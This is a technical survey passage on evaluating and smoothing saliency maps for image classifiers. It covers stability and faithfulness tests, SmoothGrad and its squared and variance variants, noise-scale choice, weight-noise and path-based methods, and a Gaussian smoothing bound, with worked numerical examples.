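The mildest stability test adds random noise to the input and keeps only the copies that get the same prediction. If the noise changes the predicted label, the map should change too, so including those copies would penalise a faithful method. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) added Gaussian noise to images, checked that the prediction held, and computed the SSIM between the maps for the clean and noisy images. They averaged the results over 1,000 images that all the networks compared had classified correctly. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a test of SHAP that also shuffled input values or replaced some of them with the median.

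Bhusal and colleagues found that SSIM and ROS can give opposite results. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, made raw gradient maps more stable by SSIM. But ROS, which is higher for less stable maps, rose from 11.0 to 13.1 on Fashion-MNIST and by smaller amounts on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They interpret this as a real trade-off, and it may be one. However, adversarial training also made the maps sparser, which raises SSIM because sparser maps have more blank windows. If it also makes the class scores respond less to noise, the denominator of ROS shrinks, and ROS rises even if the maps change no more than before.

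A second design retrains the network with another random seed or on other data and compares the two networks' maps for the same image. Earlier examples are the 30 copies of ResNet18 and the two networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. The networks should be about equally accurate and give the image the same label, since otherwise the maps may differ for good reason. Even then, the networks can reach that label through different features, so both maps can be faithful and still disagree. Low stability under retraining therefore matters less to someone debugging one particular network. The test also takes a lot of compute, because every new comparison requires a training run.

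In a worst-case test, researchers search for a small change to the input that alters the saliency map as much as possible. Such a change can alter the map a great deal without changing the prediction.

### Removing pixels

Most faithfulness tests remove parts of the image and watch the output. The deletion test replaces pixels with a baseline value such as black, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a baseline image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Muzellec and colleagues subtract one area from the other to get a single faithfulness score:

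$$F(x, \varphi) = I(x, \varphi) - D(x, \varphi)$$

Both tests use only the order of the scores in a map, so cubing every score leaves both curves unchanged, as does any noise too weak to change the order. Muzellec and colleagues therefore also report μFidelity, which takes the size of the scores into account. It removes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the class score with the total importance that the map assigns to each set.

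As in the masking test described earlier, the probability may fall because the altered image is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered. Binder and colleagues reduce this problem but do not eliminate it by replacing patches with a blurred copy of the image instead of a flat colour.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses "stability" for a related property. It treats an explanation as a set of selected features and calls it stable if adding up to $r$ more features rarely changes the prediction. In its example, LIME and SHAP select largely the same parts of an image, but the two selections differ widely in how often the prediction stays the same when features are added. This property is closer to faithfulness than to stability as defined here, because it depends on how the model responds to the selected features rather than on how much the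 map changes.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced together with max-sensitivity, does not depend on a removal order. It treats the map $\Phi$ as a linear forecast of how the output will respond to a change $I$ in the input, and averages the squared error of that forecast over many changes:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^\top \Phi(f, x) - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

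Measured faithfulness depends heavily on which input changes one includes. For the earlier function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ at $x = 0$, the derivative is 11 and the overall slope is 1. If the input changes by 0.1, the derivative predicts an output change of 1.1 and the slope predicts 0.1, while the true change is 0.095. If the input changes by 0.0001, the derivative predicts 0.0011 and the slope predicts 0.0001, while the true change is almost exactly 0.0011. Smoothing the derivative therefore makes it more faithful for larger changes but less faithful for tiny ones.

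Yeh and colleagues prove that, in general, the map with the lowest infidelity approaches the raw gradient as single-pixel changes shrink to zero. For other kinds of input change $I$, other methods, including SHAP, have the lowest infidelity. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real conflict is between describing the model at one point and describing its average behaviour over a neighbourhood, rather than between stability and faithfulness. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the paper also reports the size and kind of the changes.

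Yeh and colleagues also checked infidelity in a case where they knew what the model used. They trained one network to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on its caption, then asked 16 people to tell from a saliency map which half of the input mattered. People answered correctly 88% of the time with the map that had the lowest infidelity, and 47%, 50% and 53% of the time with the other three. This is limited support for the measure because the three lower figures are no better than guessing between two answers, so the agreement between infidelity and human success rests on one map. That map was made by minimising infidelity for changes to the left or right half of the image, which already narrows the question to the two candidate answers.

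Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test by Hooker and co-authors, deals with the strangeness of altered images in another way. It works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat with other percentages and with randomly chosen pixels for comparison.

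Because the new network was trained on altered images, a drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried information about the label. But the new network is not the one that the maps describe, so ROAR tests whether a map finds information about the label, which is not quite the same as faithfulness to the original network. If an image contains two equally good clues and the original network used only one, a faithful map leads to the removal of that clue. The new network then learns the other, so accuracy barely drops and the map scores poorly. The outline of the removed area can also reveal the label, for example if the gap is shaped like a bird.

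Its successor ROAD (remove and debias) avoids the retraining, so it takes far less computation and tests the same network that the map describes. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, then measures the original network's output on the result. The filled-in images look less strange than images with flat patches, and less information leaks through the outline of the removed region. Its weakness is that removing a pixel has little effect when the neighbours contain enough information to restore it, even if the network relied on that pixel.

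### Randomising the model

Weight randomisation, the test described earlier, changes the model instead of the image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* randomises weights from the top layer down, and also randomises single layers while keeping the rest intact. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) mentions shuffling a layer's trained weights instead of drawing new ones.

A companion test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares a network trained on the true labels with one trained on the same images with shuffled labels. The second network memorises more than 95% of its training labels but does no better than chance on new images. If a saliency method produces the same map for both networks, the map cannot explain how images relate to labels.

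The choice of similarity measure can determine whether a saliency method passes a randomisation test. When Yeh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of a ResNet-50, the raw gradient maps from before and after had a rank correlation of 0.17 when the gradients kept their signs and 0.57 when absolute values were used.

Binder and colleagues noticed a more serious conflict. Guided Backpropagation does badly in weight randomisation tests, yet it beat the raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input (the gradient multiplied by the pixel values) when they covered up parts of the image. They trace part of the conflict to SSIM. If two maps are uncorrelated, their covariance is zero, and the second fraction in the formula shrinks to

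$$\frac{c_2}{c_2 + s_a^2 + s_b^2},$$

which is close to zero unless the maps are nearly flat. The randomisation test rewards low similarity, so a method that returned fresh random noise for every network would get an almost perfect score. Raw gradient maps contain a lot of speckle and benefit from the same effect. A smoothing method may therefore do worse on this test simply because it removed noise.

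The rest of their explanation concerns how much a map should change. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed correlated with the original ones even after the weights of one layer were randomised, because the skip connections carried most of the signal past that layer. The test can detect a map that does not depend on the model at all, but its scores are a poor basis for ranking the methods that pass.

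### Noise scores from a single map

Stability tests are slow. For a method that takes 200 gradient steps per map, 50 noisy copies of each of 100 images require a million passes through the network. Myana and colleagues propose a shortcut that estimates the noise from a single map. They slide a 3 × 3 filter $S$, borrowed from photographic noise estimation, over the map and record its response $r_p$ at each of the $n$ pixels that are not on the border:

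$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{36\,n} \sum_{p} r_p^2$$

The response at a pixel is the sum of the scores in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, each multiplied by the matching filter value. The squares of the nine filter values add up to 36, so if the map consists of independent random noise, $\sigma^2$ estimates its variance. LINV-C (log-inverse noise variance) is $-\log_{10}\sigma^2$, and maps with higher values count as cleaner. A variant, LINV-P, estimates the variance from small patches of the map, using principal component analysis to separate noise from structure.

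LINV has an advantage over simpler measures of how concentrated or spread out the scores are, because it would detect the difference between a clear map and the speckle produced by scrambling the positions of all its pixels. Scrambling leaves the distribution of scores, and so its entropy, the same.

However, the filter responds to fast spatial variation of any origin. Its response is zero on a flat area or an even slope and strongest on a checkerboard. A checkerboard of +1 and −1 gets a $\sigma^2$ of about 7.1, while random noise with the same variance gets 1. If the model relies on fine texture, a map that shows this correctly gets a worse score. Stripes that run exactly along rows or columns get a $\sigma^2$ of zero, even if they are one pixel wide, because the filter responds only to variation in both directions at once.

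Blurring therefore improves the LINV-C score of almost any map. A map is a sum of waves with different spatial frequencies, and a Gaussian blur shrinks every wave except the constant one, so the filter's response falls, apart from small effects at the image border. If a map is pure random noise, unrelated to any model, replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood cuts $\sigma^2$ by a factor of about 180 and raises LINV-C by 2.3, although the blurred map is just as uninformative. Dividing every value in a map by ten raises LINV-C by exactly 2 without changing the picture.

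The dependence on scale also weakens the main evidence for LINV. Across 36 combinations of methods and networks, Myana and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.93 between LINV and two stability measures, max-sensitivity and the local Lipschitz constant. Both measures also improve when a method's scores are small, so some of the correlation may only reflect the scale of the scores. With RIS, which adjusts for the size of the map, the correlation was 0.52 to 0.55, or 0.17 to 0.23 without ERIG.

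Myana and colleagues say that low noise does not guarantee faithfulness and that LINV needs to be used alongside other measures. In their experiments, raising ERIG's temperature setting spread the scores more evenly over the image and steadily improved LINV, but insertion, deletion and the match with the object's outline were best at a medium temperature and then got worse. Tuning ERIG for LINV alone would therefore produce an almost uniform map.

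## Averaging over noisy copies of the input or the weights

One way to reduce the noise in a raw gradient map is to average many such maps, each computed on a slightly altered copy of the image. *SmoothGrad* motivates this with a small experiment. The researchers gradually changed a photograph, along a straight line in pixel space, into one that looks the same to the human eye. Along the way, they tracked the derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated sharply, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. The researchers argued that a local average of the derivatives should therefore be more meaningful than their value at one arbitrary point.

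### SmoothGrad step by step

To explain the score of a class for an image $x$, SmoothGrad works as follows:

1. Choose a noise scale $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value of every pixel.
3. Compute the raw gradient map $M$ of the noisy copy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise until there are $n$ maps, then average them with their signs:

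$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

People often display the result by taking absolute values and capping the few most extreme scores. Without the cap, almost the whole picture would be black. Absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs, but the sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits because it is informative when the digits are always white on black.

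Users usually state $\sigma$ as a percentage of the image's pixel range. *SmoothGrad* recommends 10% to 20% for the classifier Inception v3, and reports that adding more copies eventually makes little visible difference. Later work has settled on 10% noise and 50 copies, which Myana and colleagues use for their SmoothGrad baseline. Bacha and George (2025) use the same settings in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* to smooth maps of which parts of a training image influenced the prediction for a test image. They differentiate a similarity between the two images' effects on the network rather than a class score, but SmoothGrad still applies because it works for any quantity that has a gradient.

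The researchers chose the recommended range by eye, because they knew of no ground truth to score the maps against. They also found that the best $\sigma$ varied between images, and that smoothing helped most when the object stood against a uniform background. They could not explain why the background mattered, and said SmoothGrad might sharpen maps for some other reason, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

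### The gradient of a blurred model

With enough copies, the average approaches an expected value, and for Gaussian noise one can move the derivative outside the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \nabla (f * g_\sigma)(x)$$

Here $g_\sigma$ is the Gaussian density and $*$ is convolution, a weighted average over neighbouring inputs. SmoothGrad therefore estimates the raw gradient map of another function, the network's average score over noisy versions of the image. The convolution blurs the score as a function of pixel values and does not average neighbouring pixels of the map, although the map may look as if it did.

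A slower version of the earlier ripple example shows the effect:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(500x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(500x)$$

The raw gradient swings between −4 and 6. Averaging over Gaussian noise leaves the slope of 1 alone and shrinks the ripple:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[f'(x+\varepsilon)\big] = 1 + 5\,e^{-(500\sigma)^2/2}\cos(500x)$$

The exponential factor is 0.61 at $\sigma = 0.002$ and about 0.000004 at $\sigma = 0.01$, where only the slope of 1 remains.

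As in the earlier example, the smoothed slope of 1 predicts the change in the function well over steps much longer than the ripple, but not over short ones. From a trough of the ripple at $x = -\pi/1000$ to the next crest at $x = \pi/1000$, the function rises by 0.026, but the smoothed slope predicts a rise of only 0.006. With $\sigma = 0.002$, the smoothed slope at zero is 4.03, which predicts a much closer 0.025.

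More generally, the gradient of the blurred model is the slope of the line (or, with many pixels, the flat surface) that best fits the scores of the noisy copies by least squares. Among all possible maps, it has the lowest infidelity when the changes to the input are Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$. Choosing $\sigma$ therefore means choosing which changes the map should describe. Sarpong and Commey count the distribution of perturbations among the assumptions that define an attribution method and want papers to report it with the map.

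Noise that is small for one pixel is large for a whole image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If they range from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, every noisy copy lies at a distance of about 39 from the original. Averaging over the copies multiplies a ripple $a\sin(k \cdot x)$ by $e^{-\sigma^2\|k\|^2/2}$, where $\|k\|^2$ sums contributions from all colour values. If moving each value over its full range shifts the ripple's phase by only 0.1 radians, changing one pixel would barely reveal the ripple, but averaging over noise in all pixels reduces it to 0.05% of its original size.

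### More copies or more noise

The sample count $n$ determines how precisely SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the blurred model. If the derivative at a pixel has standard deviation $s$ across noisy copies, the average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. Changing $\sigma$ changes the blurred model itself, and therefore the gradient that SmoothGrad estimates.

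The table shows both effects for the sine example at $x = 0$. Its last column gives the mean of the squared derivatives, which some variants of SmoothGrad use.

| $\sigma$ | Exact smoothed slope | Standard deviation across copies | Standard error with 50 copies | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 | 36.0 |
| 0.001 | 5.41 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 29.9 |
| 0.002 | 4.03 | 2.23 | 0.32 | 21.3 |
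| 0.005 | 1.22 | 3.53 | 0.50 | 13.9 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 3.54 | 0.50 | 13.5 |

At $\sigma = 0.01$ the smoothed slope is 1, but 50 copies leave a standard error of 0.5. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take 5,000 copies. If a pixel has the same ripple but no underlying slope, its true smoothed score is zero, but a map that displays absolute values would show it at about 0.4 on average with 50 copies. Some of the speckle in a SmoothGrad map may therefore be sampling error, even if the raw map had none.

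Computing the map twice with independent noise is a simple way to check whether $n$ is large enough. If the two results differ visibly, it is too small. Agreement means the estimate is precise, but the map may still describe the wrong scale of change. Checking convergence over the whole picture can also miss pixels that need more copies, since fifty might be plenty for a pixel whose derivative barely varies and far too few for its neighbour.

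If a program takes absolute values before averaging rather than after, positive and negative derivatives no longer cancel, and the result at $\sigma = 0.01$ tends to about 3.2 instead of 1.

### How σ can reverse a ranking

Add another pixel $y$ with no ripple to the example:

$$f(x, y) = x + 0.01\sin(500x) + 2y$$

At $x = 0$ the raw gradient is 6 for $x$ and 2 for $y$, so $x$ appears three times as important. At $\sigma = 0.01$ the smoothed values are 1 and 2, so $y$ ranks higher. The order flips at $\sigma \approx 0.0036$. Both rankings are correct, because $x$ matters more for tiny changes and $y$ for larger ones.

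Smoothing can also flip the sign of a gradient. At $x = \pi/500$ the raw gradient for $x$ is −4, but the smoothed gradient at $\sigma = 0.01$ is 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that some pixels in a ResNet-50's SmoothGrad maps of real photographs also change sign as $\sigma$ grows. A negative score in such a map can therefore only establish that the pixel counts against the class for changes of about size $\sigma$.

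They also measured how much maps of squared gradients change with $\sigma$. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they compared the noise-free map with maps at many noise scales. The amount of change had no clear relation to how uncertain the network was about the image, so the choice of $\sigma$ may matter even when the prediction is confident.

### Squares and variances

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the derivatives $g_i$ of each noisy copy before averaging them. VarGrad takes their variance. With $\bar g$ for the mean derivative at a pixel, expanding the square gives the relation between the methods:

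$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(\bar g + (g_i - \bar g)\big)^2 = \bar g^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2$$

The cross term disappears because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. SmoothGrad-Squared is therefore the square of the SmoothGrad score plus the VarGrad score. In the sine example at $\sigma = 0.01$, the squared SmoothGrad score is 1 and the VarGrad score is 12.5.

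Most of the squared score thus comes from the ripple that SmoothGrad removes. VarGrad discards the slope entirely. For a linear model, every noisy copy has the same gradient, so VarGrad gives every pixel a score of zero, even if its weight is large. It measures how much the model's sensitivity to a pixel varies across the noisy copies, which does not necessarily match the pixel's importance. Even so, both variants did well in the retraining tests of Hooker and co-authors, discussed later.

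Squaring the gradients before averaging them can reveal important pixels that SmoothGrad misses. Suppose a pixel already has the ideal brightness for its class, and the score falls off symmetrically on either side, as in $f(x) = -x^2$ at $x = 0$. The derivatives on the two sides cancel, so SmoothGrad gives the pixel zero at every noise scale. The mean of the squared derivatives is $4\sigma^2$, so the squared version marks the pixel as important. Mehrpanah and colleagues note more generally that noise distributed symmetrically around an image cancels everything symmetric in the model's response, and they prefer squares for this reason. However, squares cannot show whether raising a pixel's value would raise or lower the score.

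### A band-pass formula that does not fit

The same paper also describes what noise does to squared gradients in terms of input-space frequency. Let $S_f(\omega) = |\hat f(\omega)|^2$ be the strength of frequency $\omega$ in the model's response. The formula for Gaussian noise is

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(\nabla f(x+\varepsilon))^2\big] \propto \int \|\omega\|^2\, S_f(\omega)\, e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\|\omega\|^2}\, d\omega.$$

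The factor $\|\omega\|^2$ comes from differentiation and grows with frequency, while the exponential comes from the noise and shrinks as frequency increases. Their product is a band-pass filter, which keeps a middle range of frequencies and suppresses the rest. A larger $\sigma$ shifts that range towards lower frequencies.

For ordinary SmoothGrad, a picture like this is right. A wave of angular frequency $k$ contributes in proportion to $k\,e^{-(k\sigma)^2/2}$, which peaks at $k = 1/\sigma$. For squared gradients the formula fails on the sine example. The ripple has a frequency of $500/2\pi \approx 80$, so at $\sigma = 0.01$ the exponential is $e^{-50}$ and the ripple should contribute practically nothing. In fact,

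$$\big(1 + 5\cos(500x)\big)^2 = 13.5 + 10\cos(500x) + 12.5\cos(1000x).$$

Averaging over the noise removes the two cosines and leaves 13.5, of which 12.5 comes from the ripple. Squaring turns the ripple's energy into a constant, which averaging cannot remove.

The appendix does not resolve this. Its derivation introduces the function

$$g(x) = \int \nabla f(z)\,\sqrt{p(x - z)}\,dz,$$

which is the gradient blurred with the square root of the noise density $p$. The total energy of $g$, meaning $\int g(x)^2\,dx$, does equal the right-hand side of the formula. The derivation then equates this energy with the mean squared gradient around the explained image, and that step is wrong in general. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients and then averages them near one image. The energy of $g$ comes from averaging first, which cancels the ripple, then squaring, and finally adding up over all possible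 inputs.

Without noise, the squared derivative is 36 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = \pi/1000$, but the formula gives the same value everywhere because it depends only on the frequencies in $f$. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the zero-noise result counterintuitive and attribute it to placing the origin at the explained image. Moving the origin cannot fix the formula, because $S_f$ contains no information about position.

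Their proof that SmoothGrad-Squared can give contradictory rankings uses the band-pass formula to compare two pixels with equally strong effects at different frequencies. It concludes that the higher-frequency pixel ranks higher at small $\sigma$ and the lower-frequency one at large $\sigma$. The proof is invalid as written, but its conclusion is correct. If the slope of $y$ in the two-pixel example is 4 instead of 2, the squared scores are 36 for $x$ and 16 for $y$ without noise, and 13.5 and 16 at $\sigma = 0.01$. The order flips because the ripple is steepest at $x = 0$, and noise replaces that peak value with an average without removing the ripple's energy.

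### An optimal scale and SpectralLens

If every $\sigma$ gives a different map, users may be tempted to pick the one that shows what they expected. One remedy from the same paper is a rule that picks $\sigma$ automatically. It maximises the cosine similarity between the band-pass filter and the model's frequency spectrum, which in practice means finding the largest value of

$$\sigma^{5/2} \cdot \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(\nabla f(x+\varepsilon))^2\big].$$

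The rule can work for a whole dataset, a single image or a single pixel. It is reproducible, which is useful, but its justification depends on the band-pass formula. In the sine example there is no best value, because the mean square settles at 13.5 and the product keeps growing with $\sigma$. But the curve for a ResNet-50, averaged over 10,000 ImageNet images, has a peak. That may be partly because these experiments blended the image into the noise instead of adding noise to it, so a larger $\sigma$ also faded the image.

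SpectralLens avoids choosing a single noise scale by averaging the squared maps over many scales, drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum. A companion map, ArgLens, records the noise scale at which each pixel's squared score was highest. Mehrpanah and colleagues read a low ArgLens value as a sign that the model's use of the pixel is fragile and depends on fast variation. The sine example suggests caution, because ArgLens gives opposite extremes at two nearby points on the same ripple. At $x = 0$ the mean square falls from 36 to 13.5 as $\sigma$ grows, so ArgLens returns zero. At $x = \pi/1000$, only 0.003 away, the mean square rises from 1 towards 13.5, so ArgLens returns the largest scale tried.

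Results were mixed in deletion tests, where lower scores are better. On a vision transformer, SmoothGrad-Squared scored 0.209 with the usual 10% noise and 0.170 with the optimal scale, while SpectralLens scored 0.149. On a ResNet-50, the usual noise setting did best at 0.157, compared with 0.187 for the optimal scale and 0.169 for SpectralLens. The transformer tests also favoured squared over signed gradients, with SmoothGrad insertion scores of 0.375 and 0.230 respectively (higher is better). However, the signed maps ranked pixels by the negative of their gradient, so pixels with large positive gradients came last. Some of the advantage of squaring may therefore come from ignoring the sign, and a comparison with the absolute value of the SmoothGrad average would have tested this.

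SpectralLens still requires the user to set the maximum noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues chose it using the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty. More noise should raise the entropy, but beyond some point the ResNet-50's entropy fell on ImageNet and levelled off on Food101, a set of food photographs. They suspect that images this noisy lie too far outside the training data, and that the larger input values also inflate the class scores. They set the maximum just below that point. The check is useful for ordinary SmoothGrad too, since averaging gradients from images that the network can no longer interpret does little to explain the original prediction. Below that limit, a sensible $\sigma$ depends on the size of change the user wants to know about, and maps at two or three scales are more informative than one.

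### Noise in the weights

NoiseGrad leaves the image alone and perturbs the network. It multiplies each weight by a random number close to 1, computes a map for the same image, and averages the maps over $m$ such draws:

$$\tilde\theta_j = \theta_j\,(1 + \delta_j), \quad \delta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2), \qquad \hat M_{\mathrm{NG}}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} M_{\tilde\theta^{(i)}}(x)$$

FusionGrad does both, averaging over noisy images and noisy weights. With ten of each in every combination, it needs 100 gradient maps.

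If the 500 in the sine example is treated as a weight, a relative error $\delta$ in it shifts the ripple in the same way as an error of $\delta x$ in the input, because $500(1+\delta)x = 500(x + \delta x)$. With $s = 0.01$, the ripple vanishes near $x = 1$, as it does with input noise of $\sigma = 0.01$. At $x = 0$, the weight noise does not shift the ripple, and the average stays at 6. Similarly, multiplicative noise in a network's first layer does not affect how pixels with value zero enter the computation. Noise in deeper layers can change the network in ways that no change to the image can reproduce.

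Mehrpanah and colleagues leave methods of this kind out of their analysis. They note that weight noise does not depend on the type of data, so it suits inputs such as graphs, where adding Gaussian noise makes little sense, while input noise can be applied regardless of the architecture.

Averaging over noisy weights describes a group of similar networks rather than one network's response to similar images. It does not replace retraining with other seeds, because the perturbed copies share the trained network's starting point and everything it learned by accident. Small noise probably does not reach the solutions that other seeds would find, and large noise ruins the predictions. A user should at least check that the perturbed networks are still about as accurate as the original.

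### Searching nearby instead of sampling

MoreauGrad replaces the random copies with an optimisation. It takes the gradient of the Moreau envelope, a smoothed function that gives each input the lowest score reachable nearby, plus a penalty for distance:

$$f^{\rho}(x) = \min_z \left[f(z) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\|z - x\|^2\right], \qquad \nabla f^{\rho}(x) = \frac{x - z^*}{\rho} = \nabla f(z^*)$$

Here $z^*$ is the best point found, and $\rho$ determines how far the search can go. The last equality means MoreauGrad returns the raw gradient at a different input, where the score is usually lower. MoreauGrad has no sampling error, but each map needs its own search, and a search that gets stuck gives a wrong map. An optional penalty on the number or size of non-zero scores makes the map sparse.

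In the sine example with $\rho = 0.1$, the result stays between about 0.94 and 1.06, close to the slope of 1, but it jumps whenever the best point moves from one trough to the next. If $\rho$ is below 0.0004, there is always a single best point and the jumps disappear, but the benefit is lost because the result varies over the full range from −4 to 6. Stability guarantees usually require a $\rho$ small enough to rule out jumps.

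### Rotations, shifts and noise for vision transformers

SmoothGrad does little for vision transformers, at least in one kind of test. Wróbel and colleagues built 500 mosaics, each with four ImageNet photographs of different classes, and measured what share of the positive score for a class fell on the photograph of that class. A uniform map would get 25%. On four transformers, SmoothGrad got 30% to 34%, about the same as gradient × input without smoothing.

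Their own method, DAVE, combines noise averaging with two other changes. As described earlier, it ignores how the network's multipliers, such as attention weights, would change with the input. In practice, the program treats those multipliers as constants during backpropagation. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, then flip it at random, rotate it by up to 20 degrees and shift it by up to 10% of its size.
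2. Compute the gradient with the multipliers held constant.
3. Undo the flip, rotation and shift on the resulting map.
4. Average 50 such maps and multiply the average by the image's pixel values.

The spatial changes are meant to remove the grid patterns that come from cutting the image into patches. The grid stays fixed to the frame while the picture moves. When the program moves each map back, the picture lines up again but the grid lines fall in different places, so they average out. On an image 224 pixels wide, a 10% shift is about 22 pixels, more than the width of a 16-pixel patch. Adding pixel noise cannot do this, because it leaves the grid in the same place relative to the picture in every copy.

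The noise in DAVE also differs from SmoothGrad's. For standard transformers, Wróbel and colleagues draw a number $t$ between 0 and 0.5 for each copy and mix image and noise:

$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x + \sqrt{1 - (1-t)^2}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

At $t = 0.5$ the image has half its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. Averaging over $t$ covers many noise scales, much as SpectralLens does. They found this more robust than using a single scale for these networks.

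DAVE placed 51% to 66% of the positive score on the right photograph, compared with 50% to 58% for the best competing method on each network. The mosaic scores are for the full method, and the published comparisons show the effect of each step only on example pictures, so the contribution of the noise is unclear. Multiplying by pixel values means that a pixel with value zero always scores zero, however much the model depends on it, a side effect that *SmoothGrad* describes for other methods. If black has the value zero, the map of a black ball on a white background will leave the ball blank.

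### Reweighting gradients along a path

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), the method from Myana and colleagues that did so well on LINV, uses no random noise. Like Integrated Gradients, it follows a path from a baseline to the image in, say, 200 steps. At step $k$ the class score changes by $\delta f^{(k)}$, and the method has to divide this change among the pixels. Integrated Gradients divides it roughly in proportion to the gradient $g_i$. An earlier variant called IDGI uses $g_i^2$. ERIG uses a softmax of the squared gradients:

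$$\phi_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

These are the most even weights (those with maximum entropy) that still favor pixels with large squared gradients by a required amount. The temperature $\tau$ determines how even they are. With the recommended $\tau = 3$, a pixel with a derivative of 0.1 gets 0.3% more weight than a pixel with a derivative of zero, while a pixel with a derivative of 3 gets 20 times as much. Small fluctuations in the gradient therefore hardly affect the map, but isolated large ones still do.

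Because the weights add up to one, the scores add up to the total change in the output. But all weights are positive, so within a step every pixel gets a share with the same sign. If the class score rises, even a pixel whose change lowered it gets a positive share.

ERIG takes 200 gradient computations, while smoothing Integrated Gradients with 50 noisy copies and 200 steps takes 10,000. ERIG's gain in stability does not carry over to tests that use only the order of the pixels. Across six networks and three such tests, its average lead over the strongest competitor was 0.44%, and on ResNet101 its insertion score was 0.489, just below IDGI's 0.492. The small differences are unsurprising because at each step the softmax keeps the pixels in the order of their squared gradients, which IDGI also uses.

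## What Gaussian averaging guarantees and how far it moves the map

The raw gradient of a ReLU network can jump when an image changes by a tiny amount, because the change may move the image across a kink in the network's function. The exact SmoothGrad map, which averages over all possible noise rather than a finite number of noisy copies, changes only gradually. If the length of the model's gradient never exceeds $L$ and the image changes by a distance $d$, the exact map changes by at most $Ld/\sigma$.

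### Why the exact map cannot jump

The bound follows from Stein's lemma, which expresses the gradient of the blurred model $\tilde f$ through the model's scores alone:

$$\nabla \tilde f(x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla f(x+z)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[z\, f(x+z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The right-hand side contains no derivatives, so kinks in $f$ do no harm. Ye and Farnia prove the bound by comparing an image $x$ with a changed image $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ has length $d$. Along any direction $u$ of length 1, the two smoothed gradients differ by

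$$u \cdot \big(\nabla \tilde f(x+\delta) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{u \cdot z}{\sigma^2}\,\big(f(x+\delta+z) - f(x+z)\big)\right].$$

The two scores in the inner bracket differ by at most $Ld$, because the gradient is never longer than $L$. The factor in front of the bracket has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sigma$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of the product cannot exceed the product of the two root mean squares, which is at most $Ld/\sigma$.

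The function $|x|$ has a slope of −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so $L = 1$. Moving from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the raw slope by 2. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed slope changes by only 0.16, from −0.08 to 0.08, which is within the bound of 0.2. A slightly more careful argument lowers the bound to $0.80\,Ld/\sigma$. No smaller constant works for every function, because the constant needed for $|x|$ approaches this one as the step around zero shrinks.

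For photographs, the bound is useful only for very small changes. Neither map can be longer than $L$, so they can't differ by more than $2L$, and the bound adds nothing once $d$ reaches $2\sigma$. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.15$, this limit is 0.3. A single colour value can change by 76 of its 255 grey levels within that limit, but brightening a whole 224 × 224 colour photograph by one grey level moves it by 1.5, five times the limit.

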